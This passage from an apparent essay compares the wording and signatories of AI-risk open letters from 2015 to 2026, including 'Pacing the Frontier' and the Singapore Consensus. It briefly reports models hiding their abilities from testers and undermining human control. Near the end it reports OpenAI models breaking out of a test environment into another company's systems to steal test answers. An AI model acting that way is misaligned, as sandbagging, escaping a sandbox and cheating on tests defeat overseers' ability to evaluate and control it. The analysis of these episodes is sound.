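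Comparing the 2015 letter with the extinction statement comes closest to isolating the effect of wording, because their language differs but neither asked anyone to stop doing anything. At least 17 of the people FLI lists as prominent signatories in 2015 signed both. If the 2015 letter had said "loss of human control" instead of "pitfalls" and still asked only for research, it would have resembled the extinction statement more than the pause letter. The fact that some people didn't sign the pause letter is therefore poor evidence that FLI would have lost signatures in 2015 by using a stronger word.

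### Careful wording in 2026

Organisers still use careful language. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warn of a real risk that AI's abilities will grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing progress if necessary, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, calls the language "notably careful and slightly vague".

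Willison (2026) reports that within days the statement had 1,324 signers, including Ilya Sutskever, who had also signed the 2015 letter. The first day's list, copied in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), also includes Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, and János Kramár, who gave "major input" to the research priorities document. Both now work at Google. Dean Ball, who had objected to the superintelligence statement and had since joined OpenAI, also signed.

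In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi argues that the letter got these signatures because of its wording. The drafters wrote about "pacing" development instead of pausing it, asked only for preparation, and avoided describing the full danger, so people could sign without endorsing any particular view of the risk. He thinks the word "stop" would have lost many of the signers, but nobody tested this, just as nobody tested the effect of the wording in 2015.

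Nate Soares of MIRI had been delighted by the much weaker consensus in Puerto Rico, but in 2026 he called the statement "decent by the standards of 2024" and accused its drafters of playing down the danger. The statement opens by saying that AI could bring about a much better future but that this is "not guaranteed". Soares replied that engineers would look bad if they began a joint statement about a dangerous bridge by praising the commutes it might allow. He also thought "emerging risks" was ambiguous, because readers would take it to mean the recent security incidents, while many signers would be thinking of machines that replace humanity. Much the same criticism applies to "potential pitfalls" in the 2015 letter.

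Careful wording didn't bring in most of the industry. Zvi quotes an estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind had signed. Many of the others do not do research and may never have considered signing, but we can learn little from even a long list of names about the people who are not on it. The signers also disagreed with one another, as The Decoder noticed from the comments they left beside their names.

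*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* follows the 2015 approach more closely. Singapore brought researchers, companies and officials together in May 2026 to agree on which AI safety research the world needed most. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. Russell, Bengio and Tegmark were on the steering committee, and Jaan Tallinn, who had paid for the Puerto Rico meeting, also contributed.

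They would have recognised the method from FLI's work in 2014. The first edition of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) started from existing lists of research topics, and its organisers revised the draft through several rounds of written and in-person comments to "synthesise points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". FLI had gathered ideas, circulated a growing list and taken comments in much the same way. Some of the headings are also similar. The Singapore document has sections on validation, verification and control, and the 2015 research priorities document had validity, verification, security and control.

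The 2026 edition describes itself as "a scientific consensus on technical AI safety research priorities, not a policy document". It says rivals can agree on such priorities because research on managing AI's risks is often an "area of mutual interest", and sharing it benefits everyone "at little to no competitive cost". The same was true in 2015, when Google and Facebook researchers could both recommend research on robust AI without giving anything up, although the letter's signers didn't say so as frankly.

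The language, however, is no longer mild. The title includes "AI safety", a phrase missing from the 2015 letter. The contributors write about pandemic-scale biological threats and models that conceal their abilities from testers. They describe AI behaviour that undermines human control as a problem testers already face, and as an early warning of "loss of control scenarios". They also say that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives for companies to use them, which goes further than anything in the 2015 letter. The contributors are named because they took part in the process, so they may have endorsed less than signatories would. Still, they had no evident difficulty putting their names to a consensus research agenda that describes what could go wrong.

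### What had changed since 2015

All this is weak evidence of how AI researchers would have reacted to a stronger letter in 2015, because people who signed later warnings had seen AI do things that nobody in San Juan had seen. When Etzioni argued with Musk and Hawking in December 2014, he pointed out that the best software couldn't pass a fourth-grader's science test. GPT-4 could do far more than that in 2023. A week before "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems to steal the answers to a test. Altman, whom Axios describes as a leading proponent of accelerating AI, then said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

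Public opinion had changed too. In a US poll that FLI released with its 2025 statement, 64% of adults said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the existing lack of regulation. FLI commissioned the poll and had an interest in the result, and there is no matching survey from 2015 to compare it with. But researchers who had feared looking like cranks in 2015 were less likely to have that fear after hundreds of respected colleagues had signed a sentence about extinction. The Center for AI Safety took the breadth of support for the 2025 statement as a sign that "opinions are changing".

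The signatories' beliefs had also changed, in some cases a lot. In 2016 Bengio was more worried about weapons, advertising and jobs than about computers taking over. By 2025 he was saying that the most advanced systems could surpass most people at most mental tasks "within just a few years", and asking for a prohibition. His later signatures show what he would accept after changing his mind, and he might have refused the same words in 2015. The 2015 letter may have contributed to such changes by making the subject respectable. If so, people accepted strong wording later partly because FLI had begun with mild wording.

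People whose views stayed roughly the same are more useful to look at, and LeCun is probably the best example. He signed in 2015, when he thought an AI uprising very unlikely but worth planning for, and he remained a prominent sceptic. He did not sign the pause letter, and he had not signed the extinction statement when it was released. His absence from the extinction statement may have had something to do with his employer, since nobody from Meta, Facebook's parent company, had signed it at that point. But FLI would probably have lost his signature in 2015 too if the letter had included a sentence about extinction, and he was then running one of the most important AI laboratories in the world.
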